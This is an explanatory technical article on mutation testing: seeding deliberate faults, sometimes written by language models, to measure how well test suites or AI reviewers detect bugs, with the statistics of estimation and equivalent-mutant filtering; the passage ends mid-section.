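# Language models that write seeded faults to test other assessors

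## Background: measuring a fault-finder with faults put in on purpose

A seeded fault is a defect that someone deliberately puts into a piece of work to see whether a checker finds it. The practice comes from software engineering, where programmers since the 1970s have broken working programs in small ways to learn how good their tests are. Since 2024, researchers and companies have also had language models write the faults, and the checker being tested may itself be a language model.

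To find out what share of the bugs in its code a reviewer catches, a company would have to divide the number caught by the number present, and nobody knows the second number. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, notes that people usually know how many faults they have detected but not how many remain. Seeding adds a known number of faults, so the company can calculate what share of those the reviewer catches.

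The assessor is whatever is being tested for its ability to find faults, whether a test suite, an analysis tool, a human reviewer or an AI reviewer. A real fault is a defect that a person or a model introduced unintentionally. An assessor's detection rate is the share of faulty items that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of correct items that it flags as faulty. Both rates matter because an assessor that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. Seeded faults only help measure the detection rate. Measuring the false-alarm rate requires work that is believably correct, which can be surprisingly hard to find.

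### One small program

Goran Petrovic, the engineer who brought this kind of testing to Google, used an age check as an example on the podcast Software Engineering Radio. A function takes a visitor's age in whole years and returns `age >= 18`. Its test suite checks that age 30 gives true and age 10 gives false. Both tests pass, and together they run every line of the function. We can then make four copies of the function and change one thing in each.

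| The copy returns | Age 30 (should be true) | Age 10 (should be false) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| `age <= 18` | false | true | killed |
| always true | true | true | killed |
| `age > 18` | true | false | survives |
| `age > 17` | true | false | survives |

Each altered copy is a mutant. A test suite kills a mutant if at least one test fails on it, and the mutant survives if every test passes. For whole numbers, the copy with `age > 17` behaves exactly like the original, so no test can kill it. Testers call this an equivalent mutant. The mutation score is the number of killed mutants divided by the number of mutants believed not to be equivalent. The score here is two out of three. The definition uses "believed" because no automatic method can settle equivalence for every program, as *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing* (Jia and Harman, 2011) explains. A third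 test, which checks that age 18 gives true, kills the `age > 18` mutant and raises the score to three out of three.

That third test was worth adding even if no programmer would ever type `>` by mistake, because the surviving mutant revealed a boundary that nobody had checked. Mutants can therefore be used both to grade a test suite and to suggest what to add to it. The choice of faults matters much more for grading.

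A test also needs an oracle, which is whatever decides what the correct behaviour is (for example, that an eighteen-year-old counts as an adult). The oracle may be a specification, a trusted test suite, an earlier version of the program or a person. It can be easy to forget in mutation testing, because a test kills a mutant by showing that it behaves differently from the original, and the original may be wrong. This happened in the worked example in *Fault-Based Testing*, a program that converts line endings between Unix, DOS and Macintosh text files. An input that mixed DOS and Unix endings should have exposed a mutant with one statement missing, but it didn't, because the original failed in the same way. One of the chapter's authors had been using the program regularly and believed it correct. Checking against an expected output would have revealed the fault at once, but someone has to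 supply that output, and Jia and Harman note that this is often the most expensive part of testing. A demanding set of mutants adds to the expense because it calls for more tests.

### Estimating the faults nobody found

Seeding can also give an estimate of how many real faults remain. Writers on software testing usually credit the method to Harlan Mills, who described it at IBM in 1972. Put 50 faults into a program without telling the testers. Suppose they come back with 52 faults, of which 40 are yours and 12 are new to everyone. Their detection rate on seeded faults is 40 out of 50, or 80%. If they find real faults at the same rate, then

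estimated real faults = real faults found ÷ detection rate on seeded faults = 12 ÷ 0.8 = 15,

and 3 real faults are still in the program.

Now suppose that the real faults are subtler than the seeded ones and the testers find only 40% of them. Then there were 12 ÷ 0.4 = 30 real faults, and the testers missed 18. They report the same counts in both cases, 40 seeded faults and 12 real ones, so no one can tell from the data that the estimate is wrong.

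The size of the error is easy to work out in general. Call the detection rate *p* on seeded faults and *q* on real ones. The estimated total is too low by a factor of *p*/*q*, which is 2 in this example. But the number of missed faults, which is what a company deciding whether to ship cares about, is off by more: 18 against 3, a factor of 6. The error can also run the other way. If the seeded faults are harder than the real ones, the assessor looks worse than it is and the estimate sends people hunting for bugs that don't exist. (Chance adds some noise even when the two rates agree. Testers who catch each of 15 real faults with probability 0.8 will catch 12 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.5.)

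The estimate assumes that seeded faults are as hard to find as real ones. *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* (Cameron, 2013), a set of university notes, states that the rate at which testers discover seeded faults is informative about testing as a whole only if those faults are representative of real ones. This is why the realism of seeded faults matters.

*Fault-Based Testing* uses fish to explain the assumption. Wildlife officers tag 1,000 chub and release them into a lake. Fishermen then report catching 50 tagged chub and 300 untagged ones, so the lake holds about 6,000 untagged chub. The same tags can't be used to estimate the number of trout unless trout are as easy to catch as chub or someone knows how much harder they are. Seeded faults are like the chub, and real faults are like the trout. The officers could tag some trout, but a tester can't do the equivalent with known real faults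 because people can't be made to forget them. The chapter also warns that the estimate is no longer justified if testers design their tests to catch the particular faults that were seeded. The same list of faults therefore can't safely be used both to guide test writing and to measure independently how good the tests are.

An early experiment gives mixed evidence on whether seeded faults are about as hard to find as real ones. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* describes how researchers seeded single errors into 17 Pascal programs, written independently to do the same job, to produce 408 faulty versions. They measured difficulty by the average time until a version failed. Some seeded errors were very hard to find and others easy, and the same was true of the programmers' own errors. The researchers took this as support for the idea that the two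 kinds are roughly equally difficult. However, errors of the same type varied a lot in difficulty, and occasionally a seeded error corrected a real one. The support is also weaker than it first appears, because two groups of faults can cover the same range of difficulty and still have quite different average detection rates, and the estimate depends on the averages. Time to failure also measures how readily running the program exposes a fault, which need not match how readily a reviewer spots it by reading.

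### Faults made by rule

For most of the field's history, tools seeded faults using fixed rules. Each rule, or mutation operator, describes a small edit, such as changing `<` to `<=`, turning a plus into a minus, replacing one variable with another of the same type, or deleting a statement. The tool applies each rule wherever it fits, and every application produces one rule-based mutant. Mothra, an early system for Fortran, had 22 such rules. Petrovic calls statement deletion the most boring mutant, and also the most common, since it can be applied to almost any line.

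Rules are easy to apply and repeatable, but many of the mutants they produce are useless because they don't compile or break so badly that almost any test would catch them. A change from `<` to `<=` also poorly represents how software goes wrong. The case for using such edits anyway rests on two hypotheses, which Jia and Harman trace to *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978).

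The competent programmer hypothesis holds that programmers mostly write programs that are nearly right. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, state it more exactly as the assumption that either the program or some program "close" to it is correct. Under this hypothesis, testers can show that a program is correct by ruling out the close alternatives. They need a set of inputs on which the program gives the right answers, and on which every close program that behaves differently gives a different answer at least once. If the program were incorrect, some close program would be correct, and it would give a different answer on at least one of these inputs. That is impossible, because both programs would give the right answer on every input in the set.

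The argument is sound, but the number of close programs is enormous. The coupling effect is the hypothesis that tests which catch all the simple faults will also catch most of the complicated ones. If it holds, a tester needs only mutants that differ from the original by one small edit. The usual reason for believing it is that a complicated change amounts to several small ones, and a test that detects one of the small changes will detect the whole unless the others mask it. Budd and colleagues treated the coupling effect as an open question and studied it for particular kinds of program.

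Later experiments supported the coupling effect. Jia and Harman describe work by the software-testing researcher Jeff Offutt, who took tests written to kill mutants with a single edit and ran them on mutants with two or three edits. The tests killed over 99% of them. However, Offutt's complex faults were combinations of the same simple edits, so the result shows that tests for simple mutants also catch complex mutants, but not that they catch the faults people really make. Offutt gave these two claims separate names. A programmer who never realised that a refund can arrive after an account has closed has written a program more than one or two edits away from the right one. The competent programmer hypothesis fails in that case, and the argument depends entirely on the coupling effect.

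*Fault-Based Testing* calls full acceptance of these assumptions a "leap of faith". It recommends the technique to people who don't make that leap, provided they remember that any conclusion is only as good as the choice of faults. Petrovic says on the podcast that mutants don't have to look like real bugs as long as they correlate with them, meaning that tests that stop the mutants also stop the bugs. Without that correlation, he says, mutation testing makes no sense.

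### Mutation testing at Google before language models

Petrovic's first attempt at mutation testing shows why it stayed out of ordinary programming for so long. He ran an early version on his own small team's code, and it returned tens of thousands of surviving mutants. He read three pages, closed the file and left it alone for weeks. He also roughly estimated that computing one mutation score for Google's two billion lines of code would have taken all the world's computers seven billion years.

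Discarding nearly all the mutants made mutation testing workable. *An Industrial Application of Mutation Testing* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that looks only at code a programmer has just changed and shows at most one surviving mutant per changed line, as a comment in the code review tool. The programmer can add a test, alter the code or ignore the mutant, and can mark it as useful or not. The engineers use those marks to learn which kinds of mutant to suppress. One example is blanking out the text of a log message, which a test could detect but nobody should write a test for. Another is changing the initial capacity of a list, which affects only speed. With this feedback, the share of mutants that programmers found useful rose from 20% to 80%, while the system evaluated 400,000 mutants a month. According to the podcast, the system went from being used in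 fewer than a hundred code reviews in 2016 to being used by tens of thousands of engineers by 2021.

The same team measured what happens without the filtering. They had a tool apply its rules to three well-tested pieces of Lang, an open-source Java project. It made 3,219 mutants, and the project's own tests failed to kill about a fifth of them. After an automatic test generator had killed some more, the researchers examined 428 survivors by hand and found that 340 were equivalent. This took an average of 4.6 minutes per mutant, or nearly 33 hours in all. They judged 140 of the 428 to be a waste of a programmer's time, some because they were equivalent and some because the only test that would kill them was pointless. They concluded that killing every mutant is neither practical nor desirable.

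Google's filter relies on programmers' opinions of which mutants are "useful", which are little direct evidence of how many real faults the extra tests stopped. Petrović and colleagues also worry that showing programmers only the mutants they like may leave the tests weak where programmers have blind spots. They warn that using fewer mutants weakens the link to real faults, which was already far from perfect. The choice of seeded faults affects what they can measure, so the same worry applies when a language model chooses them.

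Elsewhere the method stayed mostly in research. The barriers listed by Meta (2025) include unrealistic mutants, the sheer number of mutants, equivalent mutants and computing cost. At Meta, an engineer now describes a kind of fault in plain words, such as a message reaching the wrong audience, and a language model writes faults of that kind. Early evidence supports the switch. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that mutants from language models behaved more like real bugs than rule-based mutants did, though more of them failed to compile.

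Two questions remain. Are faults written by a language model more realistic than faults made by a fixed rule, in that they are about as hard to find as real faults and are caught by the same tests? And when the assessor is also an AI, how far can testing it on faults written by another AI justify trusting it, given that somebody would first have to check those faults?

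## Getting a language model to write faults

The fault-writer is the language model that writes the seeded faults. What it writes depends on how much of the program it receives, how much it may change, and whether it receives the tests as well. A small function is enough to compare the designs. It decides whether someone may read a post on a social network:

```
if is_blocked: return False
return is_public or is_friend
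```

The function denies access to anyone the post's author has blocked. Everyone else can read the post if it is public or if they are the author's friend. The test suite has two tests, both on a private post. One checks that a friend can read it, and the other checks that a blocked friend cannot.

A rule-based tool might swap `or` for `and`. The friend can then no longer read the private post, so the first test kills the mutant. A language model might instead change the first line to `if is_blocked and is_friend`, so that the block applies only to friends. Both tests still pass, but a blocked stranger can read every public post.

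Some rule-based mutants also survive these two tests. Replacing `is_public` with `True` lets strangers read private posts, and neither test involves a stranger. Two more tests would check that a stranger cannot read a private post but can read a public one. Together, the four tests kill every mutant made by swapping `or` for `and`, deleting a line, replacing one of the three conditions with another, or forcing a condition to true or false. The language model's version survives all four, and only a test with a blocked stranger and a public post kills it.

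### Filling in a blank

The earliest of these designs let the model choose only one token (a single word, number or symbol) at a time. *μBERT* (Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2022) used CodeBERT, a small model trained on about 6.4 million programs to guess a missing token. The tool hides one token, passes the model up to 512 tokens of code, and makes a mutant from each of the five most likely guesses. It then discards mutants that match the original or don't compile. When it hid the `%` in `year % 4`, part of a leap-year check, two of the five guesses were `%` and two were `/`, which left two mutants, `year / 4` and `year - 4`.

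The argument for this design is that likely tokens produce natural-looking code that a competent programmer might write. But CodeBERT often predicts the original token, so the mutants come from its lower-ranked predictions, which aren't necessarily the mistakes people make.

In the post function, filling one blank can turn `or` into `and` but can't add `and is_friend`. *Efficient Mutation Testing via Pre-Trained Language Models* (2023) describes a later version of the tool that also adds new conditions to the code, then hides and refills the tokens inside them, so it could in principle produce the blocked-user fault.

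*LLMorpheus* (Tip, Bell and Schäfer, 2024) expanded the blank from a token to a whole expression and used a general-purpose instruction-following model to fill it. Fixed rules still determine where the blanks go: the conditions of `if` statements and loops, the headers of loops, and the functions and arguments in calls. For each blank, the model receives the original fragment and up to 200 lines of surrounding code, with a placeholder marking the blank. It returns three buggy replacements, each with a short explanation of how the behaviour would change.

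LLMorpheus favours faults in decisions and function calls that use names from the surrounding code. In a JavaScript library for zipping folders, one mutant checked for write access where the program needed read access, and another waited for the "end" event instead of the "close" event. StrykerJS, a rule-based tool for JavaScript, can't make the first. In the post function, the blocked check would get a placeholder, and the model could fill it with `is_blocked and is_friend`. The second line would get no placeholder because it is neither a condition of an `if` nor a call, so LLMorpheus would not make the simple swap of `or` for `and` there.

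Across 13 packages, LLMorpheus produced 6,712 mutants, of which 3,155 survived the packages' own tests. StrykerJS produced 4,969, of which 1,956 survived. Most of the difference in survivors comes from a single package, which supplied more than half of the LLMorpheus survivors. Without it, the counts are 1,363 for LLMorpheus and 1,029 for StrykerJS. Tip and colleagues also examined a sample of survivors by hand and judged about a fifth of those from LLMorpheus to be equivalent mutants, compared with about 1% of those from StrykerJS.

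Unlike rules, a language model may produce different mutants each time it runs. When one version of Meta's CodeLlama was run five times at its least random setting, 89% to 99% of the mutants, depending on the package, appeared in every run. The mutants from three other models varied considerably even at that setting. Anyone comparing two test suites, or one suite before and after a change, should therefore save and reuse the mutants.

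### Choosing the lines and supplying examples

BugFarm, another tool from before 2025, lets the model rewrite whole lines. Wang and colleagues worked out from its published prompt that BugFarm numbers the lines of a Java method, has a small model pick the lines to change, and has a large model write three new versions with those lines altered. The tool aims to produce bugs that are hard to detect, so it looks for the lines that get the least weight in a model's internal processing of the code (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*). Faults selected this way will tend to be harder to detect than average.

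A model that writes whole lines can produce either fault in the post function, or one that spans both lines, but its output is longer. BugFarm returns the entire method each time, at about 367 tokens per mutant, compared with about 74 for LLMorpheus.

Wang and colleagues' own design, LLMut, gives the model a whole method, the code to mutate, and six examples of real bugs, each paired with the correct code. The examples come from QuixBugs, a public collection of 40 small programs. One bug swaps the two arguments of a call, and two others replace a condition with `true`. A single request covers all the mutants, one per line of code, so each mutant takes only about 59 tokens of output.

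The examples made very little difference. Wang and colleagues varied the prompt on 306 real bugs and counted the bugs for which at least one mutant failed a test that also exposes the bug. The share was 85.0% with the examples and 84.7% without them for GPT-4o, and 85.5% with them and 85.8% without them for DeepSeek-V3. More mutants compiled when the researchers left the examples out, and supplying the whole source file instead of one method made the results slightly worse. The models may have been trained on so many bugs that six more add nothing, or the six examples, which come from small textbook algorithms, may be too general to help with other programs.

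### Running past fixes backwards

Every bug fix in a project's history contains a faulty version of some code and a corrected one. Repair tools learn to turn the faulty version into the corrected one. A model can also learn to turn corrected code into faulty code, and its faults should then resemble ones that people have made. LEAM, a tool from 2022, used a custom model trained this way on a large collection of fixes from GitHub. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, fewer than half of its mutants compiled.

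In *Diff-Based Code Corruption Using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking*, Szalontai, Verebics and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write bugs instead of prompting one, because the small models they tried first often wrote bugs that were too obvious. They found the same problem in DebugBench, an earlier collection of bugs written by GPT-4, where some faults came with a comment reading "Here is the bug" and more than half of the faulty Python programs didn't parse. When they trained a model to write out the whole faulty program, it often returned the program unchanged. Training it to write a diff, which marks the lines to remove and add among the unchanged ones, worked better.

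Their training data came from programming exercises on contest sites. Each of the 10,310 pairs contains an accepted solution and a similar one by the same person that gave wrong answers. The faults are real, but people made them while solving short puzzles, not while maintaining software. The researchers kept only pairs where the diff both removes and adds something, which excludes faults that consist purely of a missing line, such as forgetting the blocked check altogether.

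The trained model wrote ten faulty versions of each of 3,438 correct programs, and a little over a third of them (12,629) remained after filtering. One filter removed every version that passed all the program's tests. This is reasonable for a benchmark of bug-fixing tools, which needs a failing test to show whether a repair has worked. But it would also remove the blocked-user fault, because the program with that fault passes both of the original tests.

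*Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes SMART, a tool that combines prompting and training. SMART splits a method into chunks along its `if` statements and loops, then prompts the model for mutants of one chunk at a time. Each prompt includes the fixes most similar to that chunk, retrieved from a store of 130,000, whereas LLMut uses the same six examples every time. In one case the retrieved fix had swapped "column" and "row", and the model changed a request for the number of rows into one for the number of columns. The researchers also trained the model further on 13,760 mutants that had failed the same tests as real bugs. Other language models had written some of those mutants, and a rule-based tool had made others.

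One problem SMART addresses is that models return fewer mutants than the prompt requests. On Defects4J, a standard collection of real Java bugs, the open model Qwen 2.5 14B returned 22% of the requested number with LLMut's prompt and 63% with SMART. The tests that expose the real bugs killed at least one mutant in 59% of cases with LLMut and 94% with SMART, but the share of individual mutants they killed rose only from 40% to 42%. Averaged over all models and both bug collections, the share of cases with at least one killed mutant rose from 57.9% to 92.6%, while the share of individual mutants killed rose from 53.1% to 54.9%.

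Most of the gain seems to come from having more mutants in more places, since each mutant is only slightly more likely to behave like a real bug. This fits the researchers' finding that chunking helped more than retrieval or training did. Chunking also makes SMART use about six times as many tokens as LLMut, because SMART needs an average of 4.6 requests per method, each longer than LLMut's single request. SMART can't write faults that span several lines, because it allows each mutant to change only one.

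### Showing the fault-writer the tests

The designs so far give the model code and sometimes past bugs. Meta's engineers also tell it what kind of harm they are worried about. Kiele and colleagues took a more direct approach and gave the model the existing tests, asking for a fault that they would not catch.

The researchers used two public collections of short Python problems, 164 from HumanEval and 378 from MBPP. Each problem comes with a correct solution and a few base tests, on average 7.7 in HumanEval and 3 in MBPP. Five models each wrote one mutant, an altered version of the solution, for every problem. They received the problem, the solution and the base tests, with instructions to look for valid inputs that the tests don't cover, plan a small change that affects those inputs, and work through each test to make sure it would still pass. The models couldn't run any code. For comparison,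 the researchers repeated everything without the base tests in the prompt.

A mutant counted as a verified fault if it passed every base test and failed at least one test in EvalPlus, which served as the oracle. EvalPlus has about 80 times as many tests as the base set for HumanEval and 35 times as many for MBPP. The table gives the share of attempts that produced a verified fault.

| Model | HumanEval, tests shown | HumanEval, tests hidden | MBPP, tests shown | MBPP, tests hidden |
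|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.8% | 12.2% | 79.1% | 23.0% |
| GPT 5.1 Codex Mini | 81.1% | 11.6% | 73.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.3% | 20.7% | 72.5% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.5% | 17.1% | 57.9% | 28.6% |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 31.7% | 5.5% | 38.9% | 9.5% |

The headline figures are for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model. (The study's abstract gives 87.7%, but the counts, 144 of 164, come to 87.8%.) Averaged over the five models, the rate on HumanEval was 63% with the tests and 13% without them. Every model did better with the tests, but how much better depended heavily on the model. A second prompt, which made the models fill in a fixed template before writing the mutant, generally worked less well.

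Of the mutants that the rule-based tool mutmut made, 4.4% were verified faults on HumanEval and 5.7% on MBPP. But mutmut makes many mutants for each problem, so its total number of verified faults on HumanEval was close to Gemini's. It made 2,841 mutants, of which 126 were verified faults, while Gemini made 164, of which 144 were. Running mutants that aren't verified faults takes time, so mutmut needed 54 seconds per verified fault on HumanEval, against 37 for GPT 5.1 Codex Mini.

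Feedback can make up for much of the missing information. When Kiele and colleagues allowed up to two retries after a failure, Gemini's rate on HumanEval without the tests in the prompt rose from 12.2% to 83.5%. The feedback included the input the mutant had failed on and the output the test expected, so each failure revealed part of the tests to the model. With both retries and the tests in the prompt, the rate reached 98.2%.

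A "verified" mutant runs, isn't equivalent to the original, and reveals a gap in the base tests. It may not be a mistake that a programmer would make or that anyone would care about, and it may not be especially subtle. Typically between 10% and 30% of the EvalPlus tests caught a verified fault when the model had the tests, and the researchers couldn't show that faults from language models were any subtler than mutmut's.

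A mutant that EvalPlus misses can still be faulty. One of the researchers read the 65 Gemini mutants that passed both sets of tests and judged 49 to be real faults that EvalPlus had missed, 9 to be equivalent to the original, and 7 to depend on something the problem didn't specify. Counting the 49 would raise Gemini's rates to about 92% and 90%, although nobody independently repeated the classification.

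The problems are also small, and three tests are easy to pass. Kiele and colleagues didn't vary the strength of the base tests, so it is unclear how quickly the rates would fall against a thorough suite. Ordinary software has no equivalent of EvalPlus, so a surviving mutant is only a possible fault, and an engineer has to decide whether the changed behaviour is wrong.

### Exposing gaps and measuring detection

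LLMut's experiments seem to show the opposite. When Wang and colleagues added a method's tests to the prompt, the results got slightly worse. Kiele and colleagues suspect this is because LLMut supplied the tests as background and never asked the model to write mutants that pass them. But the two studies also define success differently. Wang and colleagues count a mutant as a success if it fails a test that exposes a real bug, so a mutant that passes the whole suite is a failure. Kiele and colleagues first require a mutant to pass the base tests.

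Both aims are legitimate, but they call for different faults. To improve a suite, an engineer wants faults that the suite misses. If the fault-writer is given the two original tests of the post function, in which both readers are friends, it can put the fault where the reader isn't a friend. The blocked-user fault then shows the engineer exactly which test to add. As with the age check, the test is worth adding even if programmers rarely make that mistake.

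Estimating what share of real faults a suite catches requires representative faults. Faults written to get past the suite can't be used for this, because the fault-writer chose them for being missed. Gemini's results on HumanEval show how large the distortion is. The base tests caught 143 of the 163 faults (88%) that Gemini wrote without having the tests, but only 4 of the 148 (3%) that it wrote when it had them. These counts exclude mutants that didn't run and those that passed both sets of tests, so they include only known faults.

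Under Mills's formula, these detection rates give very different estimates of the number of real faults. If testers had found 12 real faults, a rate of 88% would imply about 14 in total, and a rate of 3% would imply about 400.

Filtering faults can inflate a test suite's score. Szalontai and colleagues kept only faults that failed at least one test, so the tests they used would score 100% on their collection. If the faults are meant to measure a suite, the model writing them should not have access to it, and nobody should discard faults based on whether that suite catches them.

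Even so, the 88% isn't a good estimate of how many real faults the HumanEval tests would catch. The prompt that left out the tests still asked for a subtle bug that would pass them, and the study didn't compare Gemini's faults with the mistakes people make on the same problems.

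## Removing faults that are broken, duplicated or harmless

A fault-writer's output needs filtering before it can be used to score an assessor. Some of the altered programs don't compile, some repeat each other, and some behave exactly like the original. The filters below run roughly in order of how much work they take, starting with the least, so that the most demanding ones have fewer programs to check.

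1. Strip the comments that the model added.
2. Drop any version whose text now matches the original or an earlier mutant.
3. Compile the rest and drop whatever fails.
4. Run the existing tests and record which mutants they kill.
5. Drop duplicates that behave like another mutant even though their text differs.
6. Judge which of the survivors are equivalent to the original, and drop those.

Suppose a model returns seven versions of the post function. The function has two tests, which check that a friend can read a private post and that a blocked friend can't.

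| Version | Settled at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original code plus a comment saying that blocked users can now get in | steps 1 and 2 | dropped, same text |
| Second line with a stray bracket | step 3 | dropped, doesn't compile |
| `return is_public and is_friend` | step 4 | killed |
| First line deleted | step 4 | killed |
| First line changed to `if False: return False` | step 5 | dropped, same as deleting the line |
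| `return is_friend or is_public` | step 6 | dropped, equivalent |
| First line changed to `if is_blocked and is_friend: return False` | step 6 | genuine survivor |

Three distinct faults remain and the tests kill two of them, so the mutation score is 67%. Leaving in the equivalent version would lower the score to 50%, while leaving in the duplicate instead would raise it to 75%.

What should happen to the killed mutants depends on the purpose. Someone grading a test suite has to keep them, since they are the numerator of the score. Meta wants faults that its tests miss, so its system throws them away. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, report that the system generated 31,677 mutants from 10,795 classes (units of code), and that 9,095 of them compiled and passed every existing test. Of those, 2,246 had the same text as the original.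 A language model judged another 1,016 to be equivalent and gave no answer on 1,173, which left 4,660. The other 22,582 either failed to compile or failed a test, and the published counts don't separate the two. (When Wang and colleagues compared SMART with two earlier tools, between 10% and 22% of the mutants failed to compile.)

The tests also have to give the same result every time, because a test that sometimes fails at random can appear to kill an equivalent mutant.

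### Duplicates

If a model writes the same fault many times, that fault is counted many times in the score. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) points out that this can make the score too high or too low. If a suite kills eight of ten distinct faults, it scores 80%. Adding ten copies of a killed fault raises the score to 90%, while adding ten copies of a surviving fault instead lowers it to 40%.

Comparing text catches exact copies. A tool can catch some duplicates that are written differently by compiling both mutants with optimisations on and comparing the compiled code. An optimising compiler removes a branch that can never run, so a mutant containing `if False: return False` compiles to the same code as one with that line deleted. Identical test results are weaker evidence of duplication, because a new test might pass on one mutant and fail on the other.

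Even mutants that aren't exact duplicates can add little. *Assessing and Improving the Mutation Testing Practice of PIT* (2016) cites studies in which only 9% or 10% of the mutants from a rule-based Java tool, and 1% of those from a C tool, contributed to the score. Tests that killed those few would also kill the rest. Google's system avoids the problem by not computing a score, and its limit of one mutant per line loses little information. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) found that on more than 90% of lines with several mutants, the tests killed either all of them or none.

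### Why no program can always decide equivalence

Let P be any program with its input fixed, and consider a function that runs P and then returns 0:

```
run(P)
return 0
```

Suppose a function runs a program P and then returns 0, and a mutant of it returns 1 instead. If P eventually stops, the two functions return different numbers and a test can detect the difference. If P runs forever, neither function returns anything, so they are equivalent. A tool that could always decide equivalence could therefore decide whether any program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that. The mutant differs from the original by only one digit, so restricting the fault-writer to small edits doesn't make equivalence decidable.

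A tool can still be right about particular pairs. The post function has three true-or-false inputs, so running both versions on all eight combinations shows whether they always give the same result. For larger programs, a tool has to leave some pairs undecided or accept some mistakes.

Whether a mutant is equivalent also depends on which inputs are possible and which differences in behaviour count. The mutant `age > 17` is equivalent to `age >= 18` for whole numbers, but not if someone can enter 17.5. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which tests how well language models judge equivalence, ignores rounding differences in programs that run on graphics chips. Foster and colleagues count a mutant as different if it changes a value inside the code, even if the change never reaches an output. Some of the mutants they call genuine may therefore be impossible to kill by checking outputs.

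### How mistakes change the score

One failing test proves that a mutant differs from the original, but proving that a mutant is equivalent requires an argument about every possible input. When the assessor is a test suite, only the surviving mutants are therefore in doubt.

Suppose there are 100 mutants, 20 of them equivalent, and a suite kills 72 of the 80 genuine ones.

| What the filter removes | Killed | Counted | Score |
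|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 equivalent mutants | 72 | 80 | 90% |
| Nothing | 72 | 100 | 72% |
| All 20 equivalent mutants and 4 of the 8 genuine survivors | 72 | 76 | 94.7% |
| 16 equivalent mutants and 4 genuine survivors | 72 | 80 | 90% |

Wrongly calling a surviving fault equivalent always raises the suite's score, because it removes a missed fault from the count without removing a caught one. The rise from 90% to 94.7% nearly halves the share of faults missed, from 10% to 5.3%. Under Mills's formula, testers who had found 90 real faults would conclude that 5 remained instead of 10. In the last row, the two kinds of mistake cancel out, so a believable score isn't evidence that the filter works.

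People often skip this step. *Sentinel* (2021) says that scores are usually computed as if no mutant were equivalent. Wang and colleagues do the same for SMART because they consider the share of equivalent mutants typically negligible. That is doubtful for mutants written by language models. Tip and colleagues judged about a fifth of the LLMorpheus survivors in their sample to be equivalent, and at Meta the figure was 36%. Equivalent mutants also make up a larger share of the survivors as a test suite improves. In the example above, they account for 20 of the 100 mutants and 20 of the 28 survivors.

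Leaving equivalent mutants in does less harm when the aim is to compare two test suites. If 20 of 100 mutants are equivalent, a suite that kills 72 ranks above one that kills 64 whether the scores include the equivalent mutants (72% and 64%) or exclude them (90% and 80%). *Mutant reduction evaluation* (2021) distinguishes this relative ordering from the absolute score, and leaves equivalent mutants in because no method can identify them all.

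The worst shortcut is to treat every mutant that survives the test suite as equivalent to the original program. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proves that if evaluators discard every mutant the suite fails to detect, the measured miss rate is zero however bad the suite is.

AI reviewers create a further problem, because a reviewer's flag doesn't prove that a mutant behaves differently from the original. If an equivalent mutant stays in the test set, the score counts a false alarm as a detection and a correct pass as a miss. *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (2026), which used altered software diagrams to test AI judges, kept some doubtful mutants and warns that this may understate how good a competent judge is. An evaluator can avoid the problem by using only mutants that fail a test the reviewer hasn't seen. These mutants are certain to behave differently, but the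 set will lack faults that are hard to expose by running the program.

### Meta's equivalence detector

Meta's detector is Llama 3.1 70B, the same model that wrote the faults. Meta gives it two versions of a class and asks it to answer yes if they will always do exactly the same thing, and otherwise to answer no and explain how they could differ.

To evaluate the detector, Foster and colleagues labelled 381 mutants by hand, all of which had compiled and passed the existing tests. They found 137 to be equivalent. When "unsure" is counted as "equivalent", the detector flagged 82 mutants as equivalent, 65 of them correctly, for a precision of 0.79. It missed the other 72 equivalent mutants, so its recall was 0.47.

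Most of the misses occurred because the fault-writer had only added a comment, as it did in 93 of the 381 mutants. One comment described a bug in which the code no longer checked whether a user was inactive before resetting that user's custom reactions, but the code was unchanged. Such comments can easily lead a detector that processes code as text to classify the two versions as different. The paper reports that these cases make up 61% of the equivalent mutants, but its table gives 93 out of 137, which is 68%.

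Together, two simple rules raised precision to 0.95 and recall to 0.96. One removes mutants whose text is identical to the original, and the other strips added comments before comparing the two. Meta added comment stripping to its system.

These higher figures describe the rules and the model together. Foster and colleagues warn that the figures don't show that the detector is excellent at judging equivalence. The fault-writer tended to make changes that either obviously altered the behaviour or obviously didn't, and the person labelling the mutants had to think noticeably longer about only 10 of the 381. The two sets of figures also come from different samples. The counts behind the first set total 359 mutants, with 22 of the genuine ones missing. The counts behind the second total 451, mainly because they include mutants identical to the original, which are the easiest to judge.

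The counts allow a rough estimate of how well the detector handles the harder cases, equivalent mutants in which the code itself has changed. Stripping comments reduced the number of missed equivalents from 72 to 8. This implies that the detector had missed only 8 of the 44 harder cases, compared with 64 of the 93 comment-only mutants.

The detector gave unclear answers on 24 mutants, 15 of which were real faults. Ignoring these 24 raises its precision from 0.79 to 0.97, but anyone scoring the test suite still has to decide what to do with them. Discarding them all as equivalent would remove 15 faults that the suite missed and make its score too high.

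This matters less for Meta's purpose, which is to write new tests. A test that kills a mutant proves that the mutant was genuine, and engineers review the tests, so they don't need to look at the mutants. An equivalent mutant that gets through wastes computing time and lowers the kill rate in Meta's statistics. The new tests killed 12% of the 4,660 mutants that the detector had passed, or 15% if only about 3,900 of those were genuine, as the hand labels suggest.

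### Detectors compared on Java and C

*Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared a much wider range of methods on 3,302 Java pairs and 1,088 C pairs, each with an original and a mutant. The researchers used about half the pairs for training and the rest for testing. The table shows each method's best F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number. Each score is the average of the F1 for "equivalent" answers and the F1 for "different" answers.

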